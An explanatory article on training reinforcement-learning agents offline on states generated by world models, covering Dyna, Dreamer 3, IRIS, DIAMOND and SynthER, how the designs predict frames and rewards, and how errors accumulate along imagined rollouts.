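# Training Game-Playing Agents Offline on States Produced by Generative Models

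## What it means to train an agent on generated game states

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. A game-playing agent normally practises in the game itself. Researchers can instead train a generative model on recordings of play until it can predict what the game will show after a given button press, then let the agent practise on those predictions. In the strictest version, the recordings are the only data from the real game, and the agent never plays the real game until its final test. How well it then plays depends on how good the generated states were for training.

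Most of the reasons for training an agent without real-world trial and error come from outside games. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point to robotics and education, where new experience is expensive, and to driving and medicine, where it is dangerous. Hospitals would not let a half-trained program treat patients, but they have years of treatment records. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds cases where trial and error is slow or ethically impossible. A hand-built simulator can sometimes replace the real environment. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds such models, describes robot controllers and autonomous vehicles practising in simulators on situations too risky or costly to stage. But simulators take work to build, and Levine and colleagues suggest that much of that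 work would be unnecessary if learning from recorded data worked well enough.

I think most researchers would agree that the main reason for using games to study training on generated states is that they can check the results in the real game. Generated states can also help when a game runs slowly or has no interface that lets a program play it millions of times. Otherwise the need for them is less obvious, since a game is already a simulator and nobody gets hurt when the agent loses.

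Researchers can easily test an agent trained on generated states by having it play the real game and recording its score. There is no comparably easy way to test an agent meant for use in a hospital.

### The basic terms, in a maze

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Richard Sutton tested his programs on a maze of 6 by 9 squares, which is small enough to illustrate every term. Some squares are barriers. The player begins at a start square and can move up, down, left or right, but a move into a barrier or off the edge leaves the player in place. Reaching the goal square earns 1 point and returns the player to the start. Every other move earns 0.

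The *state* is the full situation of the game, which in this maze is just the square the player occupies. An *action* is one of the four moves, and the *reward* is the number the player receives after each move. If the maze is dark and the player carries a torch that lights only the neighbouring squares, the player sees an *observation*, a partial view of the state. Two squares with identical surroundings then look the same, and the player can tell them apart only by remembering the route so far.

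In most video games, the screen shows only part of the game's state. It doesn't show what is behind a wall, and in a strategy game the fog of war hides much of the map. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions, as a function of the whole history of observations and actions, not just the latest screen. The policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability.

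The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If an agent reaches the goal on its 14th move, a discount factor γ of 0.95 reduces its reward of 1 to 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. If it takes 30 moves, the reward shrinks to about 0.23, less than half as much. The discount factor also determines how far ahead rewards count. A reward of 1 on every step forever would add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95 and 100 when γ is 0.99. This sum, the *effective horizon*, is roughly the number of steps that matter, so games with late rewards need a γ close to 1.

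According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement-learning research uses *world model* in a narrow sense, for a model with two learned parts. One gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. The other predicts the reward. For the maze, a table is enough, with entries such as "from this square, moving right leads to that square and gives a reward of 0". For a video game, the model is typically a large neural network that takes in recent screens and a button press and produces the next screen, the reward and often a signal that the game has ended. Each state the model generates is a *synthetic state*, and the sequence produced when a policy acts inside the model step after step is a *rollout*.

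Many video generators are not enough on their own to train an agent. If a model predicts the next frame without taking the action as an input, it averages over what the recorded players tended to do, as Zhu points out, so an agent cannot use it to find out where a different action would have led. When a model produces frames but no rewards, another program must score the frames before the agent can learn from them.

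### From Dyna to imagination training

Learning from a model's output predates the networks now used for it. *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a design in which an agent alternates between real and hypothetical steps. After each real step in a maze, the agent learns directly from the result and uses it to update the world model. It then takes k hypothetical steps. For each one, it picks a state and an action, gets the next state and reward from the model, and learns from them by the same rule it uses for real steps.

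In the version that Sutton ran on the maze, the agent keeps an estimate e(s) of the return it can expect from each state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the error

δ = r + γe(s′) − e(s).

A positive δ means the step turned out better than expected, so the agent raises e(s) a little and becomes more likely to repeat that action in that state. A negative δ has the opposite effect. The formula is the same whether s′ came from the game or from the model, so the agent can learn from generated states, but a wrong prediction changes the policy as much as a correct one.

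Sutton compared 0, 10 and 100 hypothetical steps per real step, averaging over 100 runs. With 100 hypothetical steps, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal, and with none it improved far more slowly. The first time the agent reaches the goal, only the square just before the goal gains value. Without hypothetical steps, each further trip extends the known route by about one square. Hypothetical steps pass the value back to earlier squares while the agent is still wandering near the start.

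Sutton called these hypothetical steps "planning", a word that now usually means something else. He acknowledged that the maze in his experiment had few enough states to fit in a table, and that the program always had access to its exact position. Later work removed both restrictions. Zidan and colleagues credit David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with showing in 2018 that neural networks could learn compact representations of a game, and that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated from them. The Dreamer agents then made such training work across many kinds of task.

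*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work from Dyna to Dreamer 4, which extends the method to long tasks learned from fixed recordings. The paper defines training in imagination as updating a policy on rollouts of a learned dynamics model, with rewards from a learned reward model and no contact with the real environment during the update.

### Three uses of a world model

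*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes using a world model to train a policy from using it to plan during play or to evaluate policies. Published successes of all three kinds often appear together, though they are evidence for different things.

Before every move, a planner uses the model to try out candidate sequences of actions. It picks the most promising sequence, typically carries out only the first action, and plans again from the next real observation. MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman play without access to the rules, searches a tree of predicted futures in this way. Its model predicts only the quantities the search needs and does not reproduce the screen. Prediction errors do not carry over from one move to the next, because each real observation replaces the earlier prediction. Strong play by a planner is therefore good evidence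 that the model is useful over the depth of the search when it starts from a real state, but much weaker evidence that an agent could have learned the game inside the model.

Scoring finished policies has different requirements again. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes WorldEval, which ranks robot policies, and successive versions of the same policy, entirely inside a world model. A model can do this well even if all its scores are too high, as long as it ranks the policies correctly. Because the policies were trained elsewhere, they had no opportunity to adapt to the model's peculiarities.

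When an agent trains in imagination, on states generated by a model, each update pushes its policy towards whatever the model rewards, even where the model is wrong (model exploitation). Wang and colleagues note that the policy can retain biases it learned from the model, even if it never uses the model again after training. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) sets out different requirements for each use of a model. Planning needs a model that responds correctly to actions and predicts distant outcomes accurately, while policy training requires more attention to exploitability, distribution shift and uncertainty. A single quality score for all uses is therefore hard to defend. The only direct test of whether synthetic states are good enough to learn from is to train a policy on them and then have it play the real game.

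### Fixed recordings and fresh play

The definition of imagination training rules out contact with the game only *during the policy update*, so an agent can still return to the game between updates to gather more play. Dyna did this constantly, and so does Dreamer 3. This is called *online data collection*. In *offline reinforcement learning*, as Levine and colleagues define it, the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded play from some other policy and enters the game only after training ends.

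Another of Sutton's experiments shows that fresh play can correct an outdated world model. After 1,000 steps, when the agents had usually learned a short route to the goal, he blocked that route and opened a longer one, which made every agent's model wrong. The agents kept moving in the real maze, and failed moves along the old route corrected their models. Two versions of Dyna reliably found the new route after about 800 steps. A third earned almost no reward for the rest of the test, so fresh play doesn't guarantee that an agent will adapt.

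He then tried the opposite change and opened a shortcut while leaving the old route intact. Only the version that gave a bonus to actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. The other models still contained a barrier there, so their agents had no reason to try it. Fresh play is good at exposing errors that make a place look better than it is, because they attract the agent, but errors that make a place look worse can survive for a long time unless something drives the agent to explore.

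An agent given only recordings from before the short route closed would learn to walk into the barrier. Further training would make it do so more consistently, because every rollout passes through the gap that no longer exists, and more rollouts would add no new facts about the game.

This can happen even when the recordings are up to date. To do better than the recorded players, an agent has to act differently from them, which takes it into situations the recordings barely cover or don't cover at all. This is *distribution shift*, and Levine and colleagues illustrate its effect with a result about imitation. Suppose a policy learns from recordings in which every action label is correct, and errs with probability ε in situations like the recorded ones. Over a game of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the policy can visit new situations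 itself and get correct labels for them, the bound grows with Hε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, leaving aside a constant, that is 10 mistakes against 0.1. The bounds differ because a single mistake can lead the policy into situations unlike those in its data, where the low error rate no longer holds and it may keep erring until the game ends.

These worst-case figures are for imitation and do not transfer to world models, but the mechanism behind them does. A world model is also a network fitted to recorded play, and its accuracy on that play does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere. Also, if no recorded player ever opened the door to the treasure room, whatever the model generates behind that door is a guess. Levine and colleagues simply assume that the data cover the rewarding parts of the game, and say they know of no useful general conditions under which a dataset would guarantee a near-optimal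 policy.

### What counts as good enough

A high return inside the world model is weak evidence that the agent plays well, because the model's errors may inflate it. The comparisons that matter take place in the real game, and they can be ordered from least to most demanding.

An agent trained in imagination should at least beat *behavioural cloning* on the same recordings. Cloning trains a network to predict the recorded player's next action and uses neither rewards nor generated states. Zhu observes that it has no explicit mechanism for improving on the behaviour it copies. If the agent cannot beat the clone, the world model has provided no benefit. How much a win means depends on the recorded player's skill, because a clone of an expert may be harder to beat than a clone of a clumsy player.

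A harder test is whether the agent can beat offline reinforcement learning methods that use only the recorded games. These methods apply rules like Sutton's directly to the recorded steps, and they can outdo the recorded players by joining pieces of different games. If one player reached the middle of the maze quickly and then got lost, while another started badly but finished well from the middle, such a method can combine the two good halves. An agent that beats the clone but not these methods may owe its whole advantage to the use of rewards, so it has to beat them too to show that the generated states helped.

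In the strongest result, the agent plays as well as one trained in the game itself, which means the generated states have replaced the game for the purpose of learning. This comparison means little unless we know how much real play the other agent had. An agent with a large stock of expert recordings might well outperform one that trained in the game for only an hour, and the recordings could explain that result more than the world model does.

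## How generative models produce the next game state

A video game has far too many possible screens to store in a table like the one used for Sutton's maze. Even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size several of the models below use, consists of 12,288 numbers. A neural network therefore has to compute the next state. The models differ mainly in what they predict: a compressed summary of the screen, a short string of symbols, the pixels themselves, or the game's own variables, such as unit positions and resources.

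### Why the model has to sample

All of these designs have to cope with chance. Suppose an enemy 8 pixels wide is about to step 3 pixels to the left or 3 pixels to the right, with equal probability, and nothing in the earlier frames gives away which. A simple network learns by minimising the squared error of each pixel. Take a pixel that will be bright (1) if the enemy goes left and dark (0) if it goes right. Predicting the value v costs, on average,

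½(1 − v)² + ½v²,

which is lowest at v = ½, so the network draws the pixel half bright. Across the whole enemy, this produces a smear 14 pixels wide, with full brightness only in the two middle columns, where the two possible positions overlap. The real game never shows such a picture. Worse, the model's output becomes its input for the following frame, so it has to continue from something unlike anything in its training data.

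A model that predicts coordinates can fail in the same way without any visible blur. If the enemy is equally likely to jump one square left (−1) or right (+1), a prediction of c has an average squared error of c² + 1, which is lowest at c = 0, so the model predicts that the enemy stays where it is. The result looks like an ordinary game state, but an agent that trains on it will learn to shoot straight ahead, because that always hits the predicted enemy, and will miss every time in the real game.

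When a game state can lead to several outcomes, the model can assign each one a probability and then sample one of them. For example, if an enemy is equally likely to go left or right, it will go left in about half of the rollouts and right in the rest, so the agent has to learn a policy that handles both.

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning*, compared averaging and sampling models of the same size on four Atari games. The sampling model fitted unseen recordings better in all four. In Ms. Pac-Man, the averaging model drew characters that split in two at corridors and eventually melted, while the sampling model's rollouts stayed consistent. But agents that consulted a model before each move did much better with the averaging model. Buesing and colleagues suspect that sampling made the agent's information very noisy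 because the agent saw only five rollouts per decision. The noise should matter less for an agent that trains in imagination, since it sees far more rollouts, but their experiment did not cover that case.

### Compressed recurrent models

Predicting every pixel at every step takes a lot of computation, and most pixels don't affect what the player should do. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2018) therefore introduced the *recurrent state-space model*, which predicts a compact summary of the game instead. They built it for PlaNet, an agent that planned its movements in simulated control tasks, and the Dreamer agents later adopted it.

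The summary has two parts. The first, h, is a vector that a recurrent network updates at each step without any randomness. The second, z, comes from a random draw and holds what the past does not determine, such as which way the enemy went. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give the steps for Dreamer 3 (also written DreamerV3):

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

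zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ), during training, when the real frame xₜ is available

ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ), in imagination, when there is no real frame

During training, an encoder takes the real frame and outputs the probabilities q. A second network, the dynamics predictor, is trained to predict the same probabilities from hₜ alone, and its output is p. In imagination, the model samples zₜ from p, feeds it back in with the policy's next action, and repeats. Three more networks take hₜ and zₜ and predict the frame, the reward and the probability that the game continues.

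Hafner and colleagues tested whether the model needed both parts by running PlaNet on six control tasks with one or the other removed. The agent did not learn without the random part. Removing the deterministic part made it perform worse, because all information then had to pass through a random draw at every step and could be lost each time. If a fact such as "the player has the key" had a 99% chance of being kept at each draw, it would have only a 37% chance of being kept through 100 draws.

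Dreamer 3 trains the whole model on a sum of three losses:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

L_pred penalises errors in the frames x, rewards r and continuation signals c. KL measures how far the prediction p is from the encoder's output q, and sg prevents training from changing the term inside it. L_dyn therefore moves the prediction towards the encoder's output, while L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards outputs that are easier to predict.

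In the enemy example, if the encoder's input shows that the enemy went left and the predictor assigned that a probability of ½, KL is ln 2, or about 0.69. With a probability of only 1%, KL is about 4.6. The max(1, …) stops these terms from affecting training once they fall below 1, so that training concentrates on L_pred. A single coin flip falls below this threshold, so if nothing else in the frame is uncertain, the loss won't correct a predictor that gives a fair flip odds of 60 to 40.

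PlaNet's z was a set of numbers drawn from normal distributions. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), Dreamer 2 replaced them with categorical variables, each of which picks one option from a fixed list. A categorical variable can put half its probability on "left" and half on "right", with none on anything in between.

For speed, Dreamer 3 draws all these variables independently once it has computed h, so their values can contradict each other. Suppose there is one enemy, equally likely to be on the left or the right, and one variable encodes "enemy on the left" while another encodes "enemy on the right". Independent draws would produce two enemies a quarter of the time and none another quarter of the time. L_rep discourages such encodings because it rewards ones that the predictor can get right one variable at a time.

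The policy in Dreamer 3 takes h and z directly as input, so the model doesn't need to generate images during imagination. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) identifies this as PlaNet's main advantage too. Buesing and colleagues found that, among their own models, one that predicted compact states was 5.2 times as fast as a standard model that drew every frame, and 13.6 times as fast when it also skipped frames.

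Some methods replace the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists TransDreamer and STORM as examples.

### Token models

A language model predicts the next word from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer can predict the next frame in much the same way if another network first turns frames into symbols. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduces IRIS, which is built on this idea.

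The encoder in IRIS converts a frame into 16 vectors and replaces each with the nearest of 512 entries in a learned table. This turns the frame into a string of 16 symbols, or *tokens*, which take up 144 bits instead of the original 98,304. A decoder turns the tokens back into a picture. The loss for the two networks adds up the pixel differences between the original and the reconstruction, a perceptual term that compares both images using the features of an image-recognition network, and a term that keeps the encoder's vectors close to the table entries.

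The transformer receives the tokens and actions of up to 20 steps. It computes probabilities for the first token of the next frame, draws one, then computes probabilities for the second token given the first, and so on up to the sixteenth. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gave the real token a low probability:

L = −Σₖ ln p(zₜ₊₁ᵏ | past tokens and actions, zₜ₊₁¹, …, zₜ₊₁ᵏ⁻¹)

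Each token depends on those already drawn, so after one token places an enemy on the left, a later token is unlikely to place the same enemy on the right as well. Micheli and colleagues started four rollouts from the same frame of the fighting game Kung-Fu Master, and the model produced different numbers and types of opponents in each.

The weak point is the compression of each frame into 16 tokens, because the agent's policy sees only decoded frames and so misses anything the tokens leave out. In the game Alien, the encoder and decoder often erased the player, changed the colours of enemies and put rewards in the wrong place. With 64 tokens per frame, they drew everything correctly. But the longer code lengthens a 20-step sequence from 340 tokens to 1,300, and since a transformer compares every token with every other, it has to make about 15 times as many comparisons.

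*Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2024) introduces Δ-IRIS, a successor to IRIS that represents each frame with only four tokens. Its encoder and decoder also receive the previous frames and actions. The decoder can infer predictable changes from these, such as the player moving one square after a key press, so the tokens only need to encode the changes it can't predict.

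When the Δ-IRIS decoder received random tokens in Crafter, a simpler game similar to Minecraft, the player could still cut down trees and build a crafting table as usual, but cows kept appearing and vanishing. So the decoder had learned the game's rules, and the tokens encoded chance events. Δ-IRIS also trained about ten times as fast as the version of IRIS that uses 64 tokens per frame.

If the tokens encoded only the changes between frames, the transformer would have to add up all of an enemy's past moves to determine whether the enemy now stands next to the player. Micheli and colleagues therefore also gave the transformer a summary of each whole frame, and Δ-IRIS scored much lower without those summaries.

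*M3* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a token model of the same name that saves time differently, by predicting all the tokens of the next observation at once. Each token is then sampled without knowing how the others turned out, which in principle brings back the problem of the two enemies.

### Diffusion and flow models

For Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, the trouble with tokens and other compressed codes is that they can lose details an agent needs. Their agent, DIAMOND, trains in a model that generates the pixels themselves by *diffusion*, the method behind many image generators. In training, the program takes a real next frame x and adds noise to it:

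y = x + σε, with ε ~ N(0, I)

Here ε is a separate random number for every pixel and σ sets the strength of the noise. A network D receives the noisy frame y, the noise level σ and the last four frames and actions, and estimates the clean frame. The loss is the squared error of that estimate:

L = ‖D(y, σ, past frames, past actions) − x‖²

To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in stages. Each stage goes from σ to a smaller σ′ by the rule

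y′ = D + (σ′/σ)(y − D),

which keeps the current estimate D and shrinks the rest by the ratio of the two noise levels.

Because D is trained with a squared error, its best output is the average of all the clean frames that could have produced y. If the model goes from pure noise to σ′ = 0 in a single step, it outputs that average, and the enemy is blurred as it would be with any other method that uses a squared error. If the model stops at an intermediate noise level first, some noise remains. By chance, the noisy picture resembles an enemy on one side slightly more than on the other, so the next estimate leans towards that side, and further steps sharpen it.

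Alonso and colleagues show how the number of denoising steps affects image sharpness in the Atari game Boxing. The agent controls the white boxer, and the model receives the agent's actions, so it draws that boxer sharply even in one step. The black boxer's moves are unpredictable, so he is blurry after one step but sharp after several.

Generating a frame takes longer with more denoising steps. DIAMOND uses three steps, each taking 4.2 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card. Training on one Atari game takes 6 million rounds of frame generation, so denoising alone takes about 21 hours. With the 1,000 steps used by DDPM, an influential image generator from 2020, it would take more than nine months. Using one step would cut the time to about 7 hours, but agents trained with one step did worse in seven of ten games in a rough check with a single run per game.

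DIAMOND can generate a frame in three denoising steps because its network is trained on a different target from DDPM's. DDPM's network always predicts the noise. When the input is almost pure noise, it can do that by copying the input, which teaches it little about the picture. DIAMOND's network predicts the clean picture when there is a lot of noise and the noise when there is little. Alonso and colleagues trained both versions on the same recordings of Breakout and used them to generate 1,000 frames. With ten steps or fewer, the DDPM version's frames soon stopped resembling the game, while DIAMOND's version stayed stable even with one step. However, Breakout has almost no randomness, so it is an easy case for a single step.

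*Flow* models are closely related to diffusion models. They mix noise ε with a picture x, y = (1 − s)ε + sx, and train a network to predict the direction x − ε, again with a squared error. Generation follows the predicted direction from s = 0 to s = 1. Taking one big step again produces an average of the possible pictures, so flow models have the same trade-off between quality and speed. Dreamer 4 reduces this trade-off with shortcut forcing, which trains the network to take large steps.

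### Unit lists, inventories and text

In a strategy game, a picture is a poor way to store the state. Having 95 minerals instead of 100 can prevent a player from constructing a building, but on the screen that difference is a few pixels. If programs can read the game's variables, a model can predict those directly.

M3 generates the next game state for Craftax, a grid-based survival game that borrows from Minecraft. Each observation contains a map of 9 by 11 tiles, with four symbols per tile, and 48 other values, such as health and inventory. The model represents each tile as the average of the learned vectors for its four symbols and rounds each continuous value to one of a fixed set of levels. A network related to the transformer then computes probabilities for every symbol of the next observation, and the model samples from these probabilities. The training loss is the cross-entropy averaged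 over the tokens.

Average accuracy per symbol can be misleading. If only one of the map's 396 symbols changes in a given step, a model that copies the old map gets 395 right, but the one it gets wrong may be an arrow flying at the player.

A language model can also predict the next state as text. It takes a written description of the current state, listing units, resources and timers, followed by the player's action, and writes the next description. The loss is the cross-entropy on each token. StarWM, a world model for StarCraft II, uses this kind of text. Text and symbols can represent a timer exactly, such as a change from 12 seconds to 11, but the parts of a prediction may contradict each other. For example, the model might subtract the price of a barracks without adding the barracks. An ordinary program can check for such contradictions, which would be hard to do with pixels.

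### Predicting rewards and the end of the game

Besides states, the agent needs rewards and a signal that the game is over. In Dreamer 3, two small networks predict these from h and z. In IRIS, the transformer predicts them along with the tokens. DIAMOND uses a separate network that takes the frames and actions as input. This network takes 7 milliseconds per step, more than half as long as generating the frame.

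Whether the game ends is a yes-or-no question, so the usual loss is again the cross-entropy. Rewards are more awkward, because one game hands out single points and another tens of thousands. Dreamer 3 compresses them with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 10,000 into 9.2. DIAMOND simply predicts whether the reward is negative, zero or positive.

A model can predict the average reward without harm, because the agent maximises its *expected* return. If a chest contains 10 coins half of the time and nothing otherwise, a model that always predicts 5 leads to the same policy as one that samples. Averaging an enemy's possible positions is a problem, however, because everything that happens next depends on where the enemy really is.

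Errors in these small outputs can do more damage than errors in the picture. The agent computes its return step by step, roughly as

return now = rₜ + γ · cₜ · (return from the next state on),

where cₜ is 1 if the game continues and 0 if it has ended. Suppose that stepping into lava always ends the game, but the model gives the game a 90% chance of continuing, and the agent expects a further 50 points if it does. The agent then values the step at about 45 points when the true figure is 0, and any shortcut through the lava that gains more than 5 points looks worthwhile. Or suppose that the model predicts a reward of 0.1 per step for standing in a certain corner, where the game pays nothing. With γ = 0.99, standing there forever is worth 10 points, as much as reaching ten goals at once. Every frame in both examples could be pixel-perfect. By contrast, a cloud of the wrong shape may not affect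 the policy at all.

Rewards are also harder to learn than they seem. If a game gives a reward once in 1,000 steps, a model that always predicts zero is right 99.9% of the time. The network also has to predict 12,288 pixel values alongside the single reward value, which leaves less capacity for learning the reward. *HarmonyDream* (2023) automatically rebalances the losses for the different predictions, which greatly improved Dreamer 3's results in Minecraft.

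Some visual errors in generated frames cause errors in the reward. Alonso and colleagues trained IRIS and DIAMOND on the same 100,000 frames of expert play per game and compared the frames they generated. In Asterix, where the player collects some objects and avoids others, IRIS generated an enemy that became a reward in the next frame, then an enemy again, then a reward. Only a few pixels were wrong, but a policy trained on such frames gets contradictory information about which objects to touch. DIAMOND's frames did not have this error.

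### How the designs compare

Alonso and colleagues also trained three kinds of model on 2.6 hours of recordings from the shooter Counter-Strike. They measured how much the generated clips differed from real ones and how fast each model ran on one graphics card. DIAMOND used 20 denoising steps in this experiment.

| Model | Difference from real clips (lower is better) | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
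| Dreamer 3 | 509 | 267 |
| IRIS, 16 tokens | 110 | 4.2 |
| IRIS, 64 tokens | 86 | 1.5 |
| DIAMOND | 35 | 7.4 |

The DIAMOND paper attributes both Dreamer 3's speed and its poor images to sampling its variables independently. DIAMOND was faster than the token-based IRIS and produced better images, so tokens had no speed advantage over diffusion in this comparison. The table is limited evidence about training agents, because it scores generated images, which Dreamer 3's policy doesn't use, and because no agent learned to play Counter-Strike in any of these models.

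The models also differ in how much of the past they can use. Atari agents in these experiments act about 14 times per second, so DIAMOND's four frames cover 0.3 seconds and IRIS's 20 steps about 1.4 seconds. That is long enough to show which way a ball is moving, but too short to keep track of a room the player has left. In Counter-Strike, when the player walked up to a wall, DIAMOND's model sometimes continued with a different weapon or another part of the map. Alonso and colleagues expect more data and a larger model to fix many of the model's faults, but not this one. Dreamer 3's vector h has no fixed time limit, but it has to hold everything the model retains.

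Only models of structured or textual state give direct access to exact game variables. In the others, the player's health, for example, is a few pixels or is encoded in h and z, and reading it out requires training another network. But structured models need recordings of the variables, which ordinary gameplay videos don't contain.

Newer systems mix these designs. Dreamer 4 (2025) still compresses frames first, but it replaces the recurrent network with a transformer that generates the compressed frames by removing noise. M3 combines tokens for pictures with tokens for exact variables. The recent large simulators that Zidan and colleagues list include Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments, and NVIDIA's Cosmos, which is meant for robots and other physical machines. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still describes Dreamer 3,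 which uses the older recurrent design, as representative of world models that work on compressed states.

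## How an agent learns from generated sequences and how errors build up along them

A model that predicts frames, rewards and episode endings can produce a better player only if a policy acts inside it and a learning rule uses the results to update the policy. Most methods keep each rollout short because each generated state is the input for the next, so errors carry over.

### The imagination-training loop

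Dreamer 3 illustrates the procedure well. Besides the world model, it trains two networks. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates the return that the actor can expect from a given state, as e(s) did in Sutton's maze. One round of training works like this:

1. The program takes a stretch of real play from its recordings and encodes it as a start state.
2. The actor computes a probability for each action, and the program draws one.
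3. The world model generates the next state and predicts the reward and whether the game continues.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the rollout contains 16 states.
5. The critic estimates the value of every state in the rollout.
6. Working backwards from the end, the program combines the rewards and values into a return for each state.
7. The program updates the actor and the critic using those returns.

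The agent needs a critic because a rollout is too short to include most of the rewards that count toward the return. Hafner and colleagues set the discount factor for Dreamer 3 to 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, but a rollout of 16 states covers only 15 steps. If a game paid 1 point per step forever, those 15 rewards would make up about 4% of the return, and the critic's estimate for the last state would supply the other 96%. The critic learned that estimate from other rollouts that started elsewhere, so information about a distant reward can travel back through many short rollouts, much as it did through Sutton's hypothetical steps.

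### Computing the λ-return

The return in step 6 is called the *λ-return*. For the state at step t, it is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁], with R_T = v_T at the last state T.

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, cₜ is 1 if the game continues and 0 if it ends, and vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state. (Hafner and colleagues print vₜ, but the value has to belong to the state after the step, or rₜ would count twice.) λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the formula uses one predicted reward and then the critic's estimate. With λ = 1, it uses every predicted reward in the rollout and the critic's estimate only at the end. Values in between mix the two.

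Suppose a rollout has three steps. The player walks up to a coin, picks it up for 1 point and goes through a door. The critic's estimates are 3 for the start, 3.4 beside the coin, 3.5 after picking it up and 5 behind the door. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the calculation runs backwards:

R₄ = v₄ = 5

R₃ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5) = 4.5

R₂ = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 4.5) = 4.6

R₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 3.4 + 0.5 × 4.6) = 3.6

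The critic's estimate for the start was 3 and the rollout gave a value of 3.6, so the program moves the estimate up towards 3.6. It also makes walking up to the coin more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.6. A negative difference would have made that action less likely.

Dreamer 3 adds several details to keep learning stable across games. Because reward sizes vary widely between games, it divides the differences between returns and the critic's predictions by the spread between the 5th and 95th percentile of recent returns, but only if that spread is above 1. Dividing by a smaller spread would amplify random noise in games where the agent has found little reward. A small bonus for unpredictable actions keeps the actor exploring. The reward predictor and the critic both start by predicting zero, since Hafner and colleagues noticed that randomly initialized networks could predict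 large rewards that didn't exist, which delayed learning. The critic also trains on the recorded sequences, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the imagined ones, which helps in games where rewards are hard to predict.

If the model misses the end of a game, as in the lava example in the previous section, the error can push an update in the wrong direction. Suppose picking up the coin springs a trap that ends the real game. Then the correct value of c₂ is 0, R₂ is 1, and R₁ falls to 1.98. This is below the critic's estimate of 3, so the update should have made walking up to the coin less likely.

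Mistakes late in the rollout matter less when λ is small. If the estimate for the room behind the door is too high by 1, R₁ is too high by 0.18 with λ = 0.5 but by 0.73 with λ = 1. However, a small λ also makes R₁ rely more on the critic, which has learned from rollouts in the same model.

### Generating single steps instead of sequences

Some methods avoid rollouts. Reinforcement-learning programs commonly store past play in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. Each entry is a *transition*, made up of a state, an action, the reward, the next state and, where needed, a marker that the game ended. In *Synthetic Experience Replay*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model to generate whole transitions. Their method, SynthER, starts from noise rather than a real state and produces the state, action, reward and next state together in 128 denoising steps. It does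 not use one generated transition as input for another, so errors cannot build up from one transition to the next.

Lu and colleagues tested SynthER on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated walking robots and mazes. For each dataset they generated 5 million transitions, set the original recordings aside, and trained three offline reinforcement-learning algorithms on the generated data alone. The table gives average scores, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert. (The robot average for EDAC leaves out the datasets of random play, so its row is not comparable with the others.)

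| Algorithm | Robots, recorded data | Robots, generated data | Mazes, recorded data | Mazes, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 59.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 65.1 |
| IQL | 62.1 | 63.7 | 40.9 | 45.6 |
| EDAC | 92.9 | 92.6 | 82.6 | 102.9 |

On the robot tasks, the generated data was about as good as the real data. This is expected if SynthER copies the recordings well, since it has no other source of information about the task. Copying doesn't explain the gains in the mazes, which Lu and colleagues suggest came from having more samples, which reduced overfitting. EDAC's gain was the largest but also the least certain, with a spread of about 17 points between runs.

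The quality of the generator strongly affected how well the agent performed. On one robot dataset, Lu and colleagues compared the diffusion model with two older kinds of generator, a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network. They measured how well each reproduced the correlations between variables, where 1 is perfect. The diffusion model scored only slightly higher than the autoencoder, 0.998 to 0.979, but IQL scored 46.6 after training on the diffusion model's data and 15.2 after training on the autoencoder's.

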